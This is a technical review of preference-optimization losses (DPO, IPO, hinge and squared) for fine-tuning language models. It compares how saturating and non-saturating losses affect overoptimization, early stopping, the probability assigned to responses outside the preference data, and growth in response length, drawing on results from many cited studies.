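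The results on summarisation were less even. Against human-written summaries, the model trained with the logistic loss won 88% of comparisons and the one trained with the hinge loss won 83%, with standard errors of a little over one point. Against the starting model, the figures were 54% and 53%.

The seven best new losses scored between 7.90 and 7.98, and all of them contained the logistic loss, usually blended with a hinge or exponential loss. This is only weak evidence for losses that never stop pushing the margin up, because the search began from known losses, including DPO's, and the gains were about as large as the difference between the two DPO models.

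The loss that Lu and colleagues recommend, DiscoPOP, also suggests that benchmark scores reveal little about a loss's shape. With s = σ(m/0.05), it is

f(m) = (1 − s) log(1 + e^(−m)) + s e^(−m).

At m = 0 this loss has a push of about −0.8, so the first step moves each pair towards the wrong order. With one pair and plain gradient descent, training would settle in a dip in the loss at m ≈ −0.12. Updates from other pairs and the optimizer's momentum probably carry most pairs past the loss's local maximum at m ≈ 0.07, where the push turns positive. The trained model scored 7.916, slightly above DPO. In a separate test, GPT-2 was trained with DiscoPOP at β = 0.01 to write positive film reviews but got stuck writing mostly negative ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that the dip was the cause.

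### Training metrics do not reveal the peak

Someone training with a non-saturating loss could try to stop when the win rate peaks. The obvious signals to watch are the loss and the reward accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin), which training software logs. Rafailov and colleagues compared both with their models' win rates.

Reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate under the logistic and hinge losses. Under the squared loss the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models both fit the labels better and wrote better summaries. It disappeared among models of the same size. The value of the loss did not predict win rate any better than reward accuracy did.

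Neither reward accuracy nor the DPO loss shows how far the model has moved from the reference. Reward accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margins, and the DPO loss can be nearly the same for two models of quite different quality, as in Kruzhilov's two UltraFeedback runs.

These results do not cover Chen and colleagues' ranking accuracy, which ignores the reference model.

The KL divergence is more informative, since win rates followed it closely in Rafailov and colleagues' runs and in Tang and colleagues' runs. But to use it to decide when to stop training, one must first judge the model's own responses to find the divergence at which the win rate peaks for that model and dataset.

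### Can early stopping do the work of saturation?

Early stopping can match the best quality of a saturating loss, according to the pooled curves of Tang and colleagues. The results for neighbouring values of β join almost seamlessly, so a run at one β can usually reach the KL divergence and win rate of another if it stops at the right time. This works only within a range of β. At β = 0.01, the logistic loss passed quickly through the region of good quality and ended far from the reference policy, and at β = 100 it had trouble reaching the best quality.

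Early stopping requires comparing checkpoints, which is unreliable when their scores are noisy. With 256 prompts and a standard error of 3 points, a real decline of 4 or 5 points between two checkpoints could easily go unnoticed. The highest score among several checkpoints also tends to overstate the true win rate, by about 3.6 points on average if there are five equally good checkpoints with independent errors.

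Stopping early can also waste data. In the dataset used by Rafailov and colleagues, a run that stops after a quarter of the pairs leaves the other 69,000 unused. The training then depends on which pairs happened to come first.

In principle, a saturating loss has another advantage, because it can stop pushing different pairs at different times. Suppose an easy pair and a hard pair do not affect each other, and the easy pair's margin moves four times as fast under the same push. Training from m = 0 by plain gradient descent gives the following margins.

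| Loss and stopping point | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, stopped when the easy pair reaches 1 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Logistic, stopped when the hard pair reaches 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Hinge, stopped when the hard pair reaches 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Squared, stopped when the hard pair reaches 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

With the logistic loss, stopping early leaves the hard pair largely unlearned, while stopping later doubles the easy pair's margin. The hinge and squared losses avoid this tradeoff. If the tradeoff mattered much in practice, these saturating losses should have reached higher peak performance in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, but they did not. This may be because all pairs share the model's parameters, so training on hard pairs keeps changing the margins of easy ones.

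Saturation's clearest practical benefit is that the stopping time matters less. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the squared loss held its quality for about 18,000 steps after the logistic loss had peaked, and it did about equally well over a tenfold range of β. An engineer who can't evaluate often might reasonably prefer it for that reason. But the benefit depends on a low target. The best IPO runs of Gorbatovski and colleagues used targets of h = 500 and a single pass through the data, so they probably stopped pushing the margin only because training ended, just as the DPO runs did.

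## What does a capped margin leave uncontrolled?

A saturating loss can hold h at a finite value, but h is the difference between two changes in log-probability. Adding the same amount to both leaves h, the margin and the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't determine how high the two probabilities are, or the probability of any response outside the dataset.

Suppose a prompt calls for a short answer. The reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 4%, the rejected answer 40% and all other answers together 56%. With β = 0.2, a pair with an h of 5 meets the target of m = 1. Two trained models could both reach this target.

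| | Change in log-probability (chosen / rejected) | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | none | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Model A | +3 / −2 | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Model B | −20 / −25 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

Each of the three losses has the same value for both models, but model B has shifted probability from both answers to ones that no rater compared.

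In a long response, the shift is spread across many tokens. A 100-token response with a log-probability of −120 has an average token probability of about 30%. Lowering the total log-probability by 20 reduces that average to about 25%, and the 5 percentage points lost at each position go to other tokens.

### Why both probabilities can fall

Every loss of this kind pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, so a fall in both looks odd at first. It can happen because the two responses share parameters. Write c and r for the gradients of their log-probabilities. To first order, a gradient step changes

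- the chosen log-probability in proportion to push × (c·c − c·r),
- the rejected log-probability in proportion to push × (c·r − r·r).

The chosen response loses probability whenever c·r is larger than c·c. This happens only when the two responses are similar and the rejected one has the larger gradient. For example, if c has length 1, r has length 2 and c·r = 1.6, each unit of push lowers the chosen log-probability by 0.6 and the rejected one by 2.4, so the margin h still rises by 1.8.

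For a single pair, the loss determines the size of the step but not its direction, so a finite target limits any fall in the chosen log-probability without preventing it. If the gradients in this example stayed constant, reaching h = 5 would lower the chosen log-probability by 1.7 under any of the three losses, and reaching h = 50 would lower it by 17.

Measurements in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) are consistent with this. When Pythia-410M was trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, DPO lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 and of rejected responses by 26.4. IPO lowered them by 1.0 and 9.4. The size of the effect varies a lot between models. With LLaMA-7B, DPO hardly changed the average log-probability of chosen responses on HH-RLHF and raised it by 1.1 on UltraFeedback.

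The lost probability goes to the model's most probable outputs rather than evenly to all other responses. In the Pythia run, those outputs gained while DPO lowered even unrelated responses, by 27.6 on average. Mouiche and Bahi call this squeezing, a term from earlier work, and trace it to the softmax function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Suppose three words have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the rejected response contains the third. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores, to lower that word's log-probability, changes the three to 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second word loses more than half of its probability although the step wasn't aimed at it. In a long response, most rejected words follow text that the chosen response doesn't contain, so training doesn't raise a chosen word at the same point to offset the effect.

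### A penalty that covers only the pair

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that puts no price on unseen responses. They start from the RLHF objective but sum the penalty only over the responses in the dataset:

average reward − β × sum over the pair of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

Let R be the reward of the best response outside the pair. If the optimal policy gives that response any probability, then each response in the pair satisfies

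log(p(y)/q(y)) = (r(y) − R)/β − 1.

Subtracting one response's equation from the other's removes both R and the 1, leaving h = (r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β, the same relation that leads from the full objective to DPO. So R determines the level of both probabilities but does not appear in the loss. With β = 0.2 and rewards of 1 and 0, R = 0.2 gives the changes of model A (+3 and −2), while R = 4.8 gives those of model B (−20 and −25).

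Any response in the pair whose reward is at most R therefore loses at least 63% of its probability. Since a dataset holds only a few of the possible responses to a prompt, a better one probably exists outside it, in which case the probabilities of both responses fall. The full KL divergence removes the incentive to lower both because it can't be negative, whereas the partial sum turns negative when both probabilities drop. Asadi and colleagues report that IPO shares this property.

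β still has some use in practice. When they trained Zephyr-7B with DPO and sampled 32 responses per test prompt, a larger β gave a smaller KL divergence. They suggest that training gives little incentive to move probability to responses very different from those in the data.

### More responses than constraints

The general problem is that there are far fewer preference pairs than possible responses, and each pair constrains only one difference between two log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues used 92,000 pairs in their summarisation study, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 responses of 20 tokens to a single prompt. They point out that the objective is therefore flat in many directions, and that many policies with equally low loss put a high probability on responses outside the data.

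One experiment tests where the probability goes, using a small tree in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each from three options. This gives 27 possible sequences, few enough to track them all. A recurrent network was first trained to imitate three of the sequences, then trained on a single preference pair made from two of those three. The experiment covered the logistic, squared and hinge losses at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

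All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, mostly to a few of them, and the pattern was similar at each β. At β = 0.5, the hinge and squared losses reach their target when the odds of the chosen sequence have risen by a factor of e², or about 7. Even this modest target did not keep probability on the pair. Individual runs were noisy, and repeated DPO runs with the same settings ended with different amounts of probability on unseen sequences, as we would expect if the loss doesn't determine that amount.

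In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. On average, DPO and IPO again raised the probability of unseen sequences, so noise doesn't explain the result.

### A counterexample for the squared loss

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved the same observation in *The Importance of Online Data*. Suppose there are three responses, and the reference model produces y1 and y2 with 50% probability each and never produces y3, so pairs sampled from it contain only y1 and y2. If every rater prefers y1 and β = 0.1 in IPO's original convention, the best h is 5, so y1 must end up 148 times as probable as y2.

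Many policies meet that condition. One gives the three responses probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0%, another gives them 50%, 0.3% and 49.7%, and a third gives them 1%, 0.007% and 99%. All three minimize the IPO loss, but the last two have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, so they are infinitely bad under the RLHF objective. The same construction works for any loss that depends only on h, including the hinge loss.

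Song and colleagues find that DPO can fail even under a stronger assumption, that the implicit reward is almost exactly right, including its level, on every response the reference can produce. If the reward is 0.01 too low on both y1 and y2, and β = 0.1, both responses end up 9.5% less probable than they should be, and the lost probability goes to y3.

The proof shows that the loss permits such policies, but not that gradient descent finds them. A real reference model also gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be large instead of infinite. RLHF with an explicit reward model does better in theory because its penalty applies to whatever the trained model generates. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is at most 2R′/β, however little of the response space the dataset covers.

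### When is a falling likelihood harmful?

Some fall in the log-probability of the chosen responses is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses, so they are typical of what it writes. The average change in their log-probability is then roughly the negative of a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and can only become negative as the model moves away from the reference. The rise and fall in win rates that Rafailov and colleagues found also appears when they plot quality against how much probability the chosen responses have lost.

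Song and colleagues give a case in which the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response should fall. Three responses have two features each, y1 = (1, 0), y2 = (0.5, 0.5) and y3 = (0, 1), and their true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make y3 the worst response.) The dataset contains only y1 and y2, and y2 nearly always wins. A model that scores responses by these features can learn from these comparisons to score y3 higher still. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy gives y3 a probability of 98.9% and reduces that of y2 from 33% to 1.1%.

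In a simulation with 100 responses, 50 of which appeared in the preference pairs, DPO raised the probability of the best response even though no pair contained it. When the responses shared no features, so that learning about one revealed nothing about another, DPO still raised the probability of the unseen responses on average, regardless of their quality. Moving probability away from the responses in a pair helps only if the model generalises along the right features, and an easily learned feature such as length may be the wrong one.

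Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined the relation in larger models in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with the logistic, squared and hinge losses, trying six settings for each. They then used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other systems on 433 prompts.

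Quality was highest when the chosen responses had a moderate likelihood. A curve with a peak fitted the results with about a quarter less error than a straight line. The checkpoints with the most probable chosen responses and the least probable rejected ones were not the best. Under both DPO and IPO, runs with very large likelihood gaps got worse after about 1,000 steps, so IPO's squared loss did not prevent a decline in those runs.

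Models whose chosen likelihood stayed high answered more factual questions correctly, while those whose chosen likelihood fell somewhat wrote more varied text and, up to a point, won more comparisons. Adding a supervised term to keep the chosen likelihood high made little difference to quality unless it changed the likelihood, and responses could still be worse when the likelihood was higher.

Shi and colleagues found a warning sign in the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose at first, then began to fall at about the point where quality peaked. Under the hinge loss it kept rising, but the ten tokens' total probability fell, so the model sampled unlikely tokens more often. The hinge runs aren't a clean comparison, because they used raw log-probabilities averaged over tokens and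 an extra term to keep the chosen response above its reference level.

### Changing how probability enters the margin

Several remedies leave the size of the margin alone and act on what the margin omits. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep DPO's logistic loss but replace log(p/q) for each response with

p/q + log(p/q).

This change, called χ²-preference optimization (χPO), corresponds to adding a second penalty, the χ²-divergence. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the trained model makes a response far more probable than the reference did. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^10, or 22,000. With both penalties, the limit is on the order of 11.

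The new margin also depends on how probable each response is relative to the reference. For model A in the opening example, the difference between the two terms rises from 5 to 25, because the chosen response is 20 times as probable as before. For model B it stays at 5, because p/q is almost zero for both responses. A modest rise in the chosen response's probability is therefore enough to widen χPO's margin, but once both responses are far less probable than under the reference, χPO behaves like DPO.

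Huang and colleagues prove that the number of pairs χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared against, whereas the number DPO needs depends on how well they cover every policy the model could represent. They assume a limit on the implicit reward difference between any two responses, including unseen ones, and this assumption excludes policies like those in Song and colleagues' counterexample.

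Their test on TL;DR summaries gave these win rates.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual β of 0.05 and a single pass, the two methods performed equally well. χPO's advantage appears under the conditions that cause overoptimization. Part of that advantage could come from saturation, because Huang and colleagues' loss clips the margin at a fixed limit, beyond which the push is zero. They did not compare χPO with IPO or the hinge loss, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the advantage comes from saturation.

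### Easing off the rejected response

Mouiche and Bahi's remedy, gradient gating, weakens the downward push on a rejected response that is already improbable. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio inside the loss by a gate

g = 1/(1 + e^(−50(s − 0.1))),

where s is the response's average token probability (a geometric mean). The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. Training treats g as a constant in each step, so the model can't reduce the loss by manipulating it.

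Suppose the chosen response has risen by 1 and the rejected one has fallen by 20, with β = 0.1 and s = 0.05. In plain DPO, the margin is 2.1 and the push on each response is 0.11. With the gate, the rejected response's fall counts as only 1.5, so the margin inside the loss is 0.25 and the push on the chosen response is 0.44. The push on the rejected response is 0.44 × 0.08, or about 0.03. The gate keeps the logistic loss pushing for longer, which is the opposite of what a saturating loss does, but most of that push goes to the chosen response.

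The table shows average changes in log-probability on Pythia-410M.

| Method | h | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gated DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated IPO | 7.4 | +1.0 | −1.5 |

IPO and gated DPO ended with the same h, but IPO lowered unrelated responses more than five times as much. Capping the margin explains much of the improvement from DPO to IPO, but it can't explain this difference. Gating also improved IPO, though it made h slightly smaller.

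Evidence that the gated models write better responses is weak. AI judges preferred them in all 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate, with win rates from 52% to 69%. But these comparisons used only 30 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 9 points, and results that share prompts and models aren't independent.

### Moving the reference model

Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference model during training. A soft update blends the trained model's parameters into the reference after every step, while a hard update replaces the reference with the trained model at regular intervals. After a hard update, h is zero again for every pair, so the logistic push returns to 0.5 and the squared loss again pushes h towards its target. The method therefore removes IPO's overall cap. If the target is h = 50, for example, ten hard updates would allow a total change of 500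 from the original model.

Even so, response quality improved. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on ArenaHard for two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, one trained from the base model and one from the released chat model.

| Starting model and benchmark | DPO | DPO, soft / hard updates | IPO | IPO, soft / hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 27.3% / 27.7% | 14.4% | 29.5% / 28.1% |
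| Base, ArenaHard | 15.9% | 21.3% / 20.2% | 17.8% | 19.4% / 21.1% |
| Chat, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 43.5% / 42.8% | 35.6% | 43.6% / 42.6% |
| Chat, ArenaHard | 32.6% | 34.7% / 32.4% | 30.5% | 33.8% / 34.5% |

The figures for plain DPO and IPO come from another group's paper. Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced its setup, so small differences in training could account for some of the gain. Gorbatovski and colleagues' own paired comparisons on TL;DR were less consistent. IPO with hard updates beat plain IPO at all three Pythia sizes, though by less than 2 points at the smallest, while IPO with soft updates lost to plain IPO at all three.

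In the tree experiment, updating the reference raised the probability of the chosen sequence and lowered that of the unseen ones. On HH-RLHF, models trained with updates also scored higher than plain DPO and IPO models at the same large KL divergence from the starting model. Damage therefore depends on which responses gain probability as well as on distance from the starting model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the benefit to the curvature of the loss. They argue that once the logistic loss flattens out, training has trouble reversing an early fall in the chosen response's probability, and that a reset restores the curvature. This explanation fits DPO better than IPO, because IPO's squared loss is equally curved at every margin.

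### Training on what the model now writes

All these methods still learn from a fixed set of responses. Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds new responses without requiring new labels. It combines the DPO loss on the fixed pairs with a KL penalty estimated from responses sampled from the current model. If the model starts to favour a response the reference model would rarely give, that response appears in the samples and incurs the penalty.

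On TL;DR with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. A Llama 3 chat model trained with HyPO on UltraFeedback reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO, but that run also included a length penalty. Generating the samples increased the time for one pass from 3 hours to 18. In principle, HyPO's KL penalty would also work with the squared or hinge loss, but Song and colleagues tested it only with the logistic loss.

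A further step is to label the new responses. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo, Zhang and colleagues had the current model write two responses to each prompt and another language model choose between them, then updated the first model on that pair. The logistic, squared and hinge losses each did better this way than on a fixed dataset. If a poor response gains probability, it soon appears in a pair and loses the comparison, and training then lowers its probability.

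Fresh sampling also suits the squared loss because both responses come from the same distribution, as IPO's derivation requires. The choice of loss may matter less than in offline training, since each pair typically gets one update instead of several. The gain under all three losses is evidence for fresh pairs, but it doesn't establish which loss is best with them.

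## Does continued pushing make responses longer?

DPO usually makes a model's responses longer, sometimes twice as long. Growth in length beyond what quality calls for is called verbosity drift. The logistic loss's continued push may not explain most of the added length, even though longer responses are an easy way to widen a margin. In the best-documented run, most of the growth came early, when any of the three losses would have been pushing, and models trained with saturating losses haven't consistently written shorter responses.

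### How length widens a margin

Chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones, though often not by much. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 79.6 tokens for chosen responses and 75.7 for rejected ones in HH-RLHF, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the TL;DR summaries. The gap is wider in UltraFeedback, where *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 269 and 235 tokens.

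A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by the same small amount, the longer response gains more, and h grows in proportion to the difference in length. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long chosen responses and learns too much from them. Whether training learns too much from them depends on the loss. A longer response adds more terms to the gradient, but a wider margin weakens the logistic loss's push, and it reverses the squared loss's push once the margin passes the target.

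Suppose a chosen response has 100 more tokens than the rejected one, the rest of the two responses cancels out, and β = 0.1. In IPO's original convention the target is h = 5, which training can reach by raising the log-probability of each extra token by 0.05. At that point, DPO's logistic push has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. It falls to 0.05, a tenth of its starting value, when h reaches about 29, or 0.29 per extra token. In this example, DPO raises the log-probability of each extra token about six times as much as IPO does before DPO's push becomes weak.

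The illustration assumes that the whole margin comes from the extra tokens and that no other pair interferes, and its cut-off of 0.05 for a weak push is arbitrary. It compares the losses at the same nominal β, which favours IPO. The squared loss that matches DPO near m = 0 has a target of h = 20, or 0.2 per extra token.

In real data, pairs with shorter winners limit the push toward length. In MultiPref, a preference dataset used in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), responses with at least 1.5 times as many words as their alternatives won about 73% of the time. Suppose that every pair differed by 100 tokens and that length were the only feature the model could use. The logistic loss would then be lowest at h = 9.9, or 0.1 per extra token, because the 27% of pairs with a shorter winner pull the other way. The squared loss would be lowest at h = 2.3 with a target of 5, and at h = 9.2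 with the matched target of 20. Neither loss pushes length without end here, and at matched β their minima are close together. The endless push becomes a problem only if the model finds another way to fit the pairs with shorter winners, so that they no longer limit length.

### A small margin allows a large change in length

The shift per token is a poor guide to how much longer the answers become. Suppose a model ends its answer with probability 1% at each token, so it writes 100 tokens on average. If training halves that probability, the average length doubles. The chance of continuing rises only from 99% to 99.5%, which adds about 0.005 to the log-probability of each token that continues the answer. The token that ends the answer loses 0.69, but both responses have one, so the loss cancels in h. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, h rises by 0.5.

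Doubling the length therefore uses only a tenth of IPO's target of 5. Even a model that never stopped would gain only about 1 in h from the extra tokens, so reaching 0.05 per token would require changing their content. Real models don't end their answers at random, but the example shows why a cap on h may not restrain length, since answers can become much longer while the margin stays far below the target.

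### What happened under DPO

Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and TL;DR at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the datasets, and a smaller β gave longer answers. The chosen responses were only 5% longer than the rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 8% longer in TL;DR, so the models' increase in length far exceeded the difference in the data.

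The timing is better evidence about the cause. In a run on HH-RLHF at β = 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, but length and KL divergence kept rising until the run ended after two passes. Few margins were likely to be large that early, and all three losses push hard when margins are small. A finite target would therefore probably not have prevented the early increase in length, though it might have limited the slower growth later.

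A bias in the labels doesn't always produce drift of this kind. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO lengthened a 0.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 289 tokens to 385, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 310 to 378. Annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, yet DPO changed the share of formatted responses by less than the measurement uncertainty. This fits the idea that something besides label bias favours length, such as the way log-probabilities add up over tokens. However, the length and formatting measures aren't directly comparable, and DPO's implicit reward did come to favour formatted responses.

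### How much of the implicit reward is length?

Park and colleagues also tested how well length predicts the implicit reward. Length had little or no correlation with reward on the responses in the dataset, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained models wrote. They conclude that the models extrapolate a weak preference for length to responses that the data don't cover.

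Rafailov and colleagues repeated this regression across model sizes and checkpoints in their study of overoptimization. Length explained more of the reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and more when a model had stayed close to the reference. The researchers suggest that a model relies on the simplest features first when it has limited capacity or limited room to move away from the reference.

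The second pattern, in which reward was most strongly related to length in the models pushed least, doesn't rule out endless pushing as the cause of longer responses. The regression measures the share of the variation in reward that length explains, and a model that has barely moved can have a small reward that depends mostly on length without writing long answers. Park and colleagues got the longest answers with the smallest β, where the models moved furthest. The regression also used only DPO's implicit reward, so it can't show whether a saturating loss would weaken the relation.

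Some of this correlation would appear even in a model with no preference for length. The implicit reward is β times the sum of log(p/q) over the tokens, and the average of that sum over the model's own samples is a KL divergence. Each token adds an amount that is zero or positive on average, so longer samples tend to have larger rewards. This isn't true of responses from a fixed dataset, which may partly explain why Park and colleagues saw so little correlation there. The figure of 30% to 46% therefore probably overstates how far the reward favours length.

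### Putting a price on each token

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract α times a response's length from the reward in the RLHF objective. Working through the DPO derivation with this penalty changes the loss to

log(1 + e^(−m − α × (chosen length − rejected length))).

A pair whose chosen response is longer now behaves as if it already had part of its margin. With α = 0.01 and a chosen response 100 tokens longer, the push at the first step is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the rejected response is 100 tokens longer, the push is 0.73. In the earlier illustration, the push would fall to 0.05 at h = 19, which is 0.19 per extra token instead of 0.29 per extra token.

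The penalty kept average lengths much closer to the starting model's. At the same β it made no statistically significant difference to win rates, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers. Penalised runs at a low β matched the length of plain DPO at β = 0.5 and had win rates close to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and 15% higher on TL;DR. They had also moved further from the reference in KL divergence. A model can therefore move far from the reference without becoming verbose, and in these runs, controlling length by holding the model close to the reference led to lower win rates than using the penalty.

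In the two-pass run, the penalised model improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, with responses almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues think plain DPO peaked early because it exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses and then failed to learn subtler features.

Rafailov and colleagues' results limit that explanation, because they show that verbosity is only one form of overoptimization. When they added the penalty to a 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, quality still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and they suspect the penalty may have made this worse. The penalised model did better once they corrected for length, but at low KL divergence it did worse than the standard one.

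A fixed penalty per token can also be too large. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that a penalty with α = 0.005 removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added. But it also reversed the length bias, so that the implicit reward favoured the shorter response on pairs that differed in length. At α = 0.02, the value used elsewhere with Park and colleagues' method, answers collapsed to 138 tokens. The share with Markdown rose to 70%, from 58% in the reference model, apparently because the training pressure had moved from length to formatting.

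Ferrara and colleagues' own method, BA-DPO, corrects for length by adding a bias term to the margin inside the logistic loss whenever one response is much longer than the other. It fits this term to the data along with the model. On the smaller model the term settled at about 0.8, which reduces the first push on a pair with a longer winner from 0.5 to 0.31. This removed about half of DPO's extra length and most of the bias in the implicit reward. The result depends partly on where training starts, because the labels alone aren't enough to determine how much of the annotators' shared preference for length reflects real quality. Ferrara and colleagues point out that the term would also work in IPO, but they tested only the logistic loss.

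### Do saturating losses write shorter responses?

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison of length across losses. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with each loss, starting either from a base model they had fine-tuned themselves or from the released chat model. They trained the base models on UltraFeedback's own responses. For the chat models, they sampled new responses to the same prompts and labelled them with a reward model, then repeated the Llama chat experiment with a stronger reward model. The table gives average response length on AlpacaEval 2, in characters, with length-controlled win rates in brackets.

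| Setting | Before training | DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 914 (8.4%) | 1,477 (15.1%) | 1,380 (11.8%) | 1,525 (10.9%) |
| Mistral, chat | 1,676 (17.1%) | 1,808 (26.8%) | 2,024 (20.3%) | 2,088 (24.1%) |
| Llama 3, base | 1,082 (6.2%) | 1,585 (18.2%) | 1,856 (14.4%) | 1,540 (12.1%) |
| Llama 3, chat | 1,920 (26.0%) | 1,883 (40.3%) | 1,983 (35.6%) | 1,977 (26.9%) |
| Llama 3, chat, better labels | 1,920 (26.0%) | 2,000 (48.2%) | 1,830 (46.8%) | 1,938 (33.9%) |

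IPO's responses were longer than DPO's in three of the first four settings, and on ArenaHard they were longer in all four. If endless pushing were the main cause of verbosity, DPO's responses should have been the longest. With the better labels, DPO's were longer than IPO's on both benchmarks. Meng and colleagues conclude that no method consistently produces longer or shorter responses than the others.

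The starting model and the data affected response length more than the loss did. DPO lengthened the base models' responses by 62% and 46%, but lengthened the Mistral chat model's by only 8% and slightly shortened the Llama chat model's in the first round. In the preference pairs for that Llama run, Huang and colleagues found that the rejected responses were slightly longer than the chosen ones, at 366 and 357 tokens. The base models' responses were also much shorter to begin with, so they had more room to lengthen.

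Changing only the preference labels can affect response length as much as changing the loss. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a DPO model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on a rule that always prefers the larger model's response. That difference is within the range of the gaps between DPO and IPO in the table, which run from 97 to 271 characters.

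The table doesn't isolate how the shape of the loss affects length. Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate and regularisation strength separately for each method, which is fair for comparing quality but leaves the losses at different effective strengths. Their SLiC-HF is the original version, with no reference model and an added supervised term, and either difference could affect length. The results are consistent with saturation slightly lengthening or shortening responses, but they rule out a large effect that appears regardless of data and tuning.

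Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, come closer to isolating the loss because they choose its shape separately from length normalisation. DPO did better than IPO on AlpacaEval 2 after a separate search for each loss. They kept DPO's logistic loss for the rest of their work, so their experiments on length don't cover IPO's squared loss.

### Averaging over tokens

Length normalisation averages each response's log-ratio over its tokens, so raising every token's log-ratio by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found that adding length normalisation to DPO gave shorter responses at every β they tried.

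The effect of length normalisation on quality depends on the data. Meng and colleagues found that it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on the Mistral base model, whose preference data had a strong length bias. It lowered the rate from 26.8% to 21.7% on the Mistral chat model, whose chosen and rejected responses were about equally long.

SimPO, Meng and colleagues' own method, is a logistic loss with an offset and no reference model. It relies more on length normalisation than DPO does. Removing normalisation from the Mistral base run lengthened responses from 1,868 to 2,345 characters and cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%. Many of the longer responses were repetitive. On the chat model, the win rate also fell sharply, but responses on AlpacaEval 2 became slightly shorter. DPO seems to need normalisation less because dividing by the reference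 model's probability already cancels part of the effect of length.

*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested another logistic loss with and without normalisation. It doesn't report response lengths, but the gap between raw and length-controlled win rates gives some indication of them, since long answers tend to raise the raw rate. On the Llama 3 chat model, the raw rate was 5 points above the controlled rate without normalisation and 6 points below it with normalisation. The gap moved in the same direction in the other three settings.

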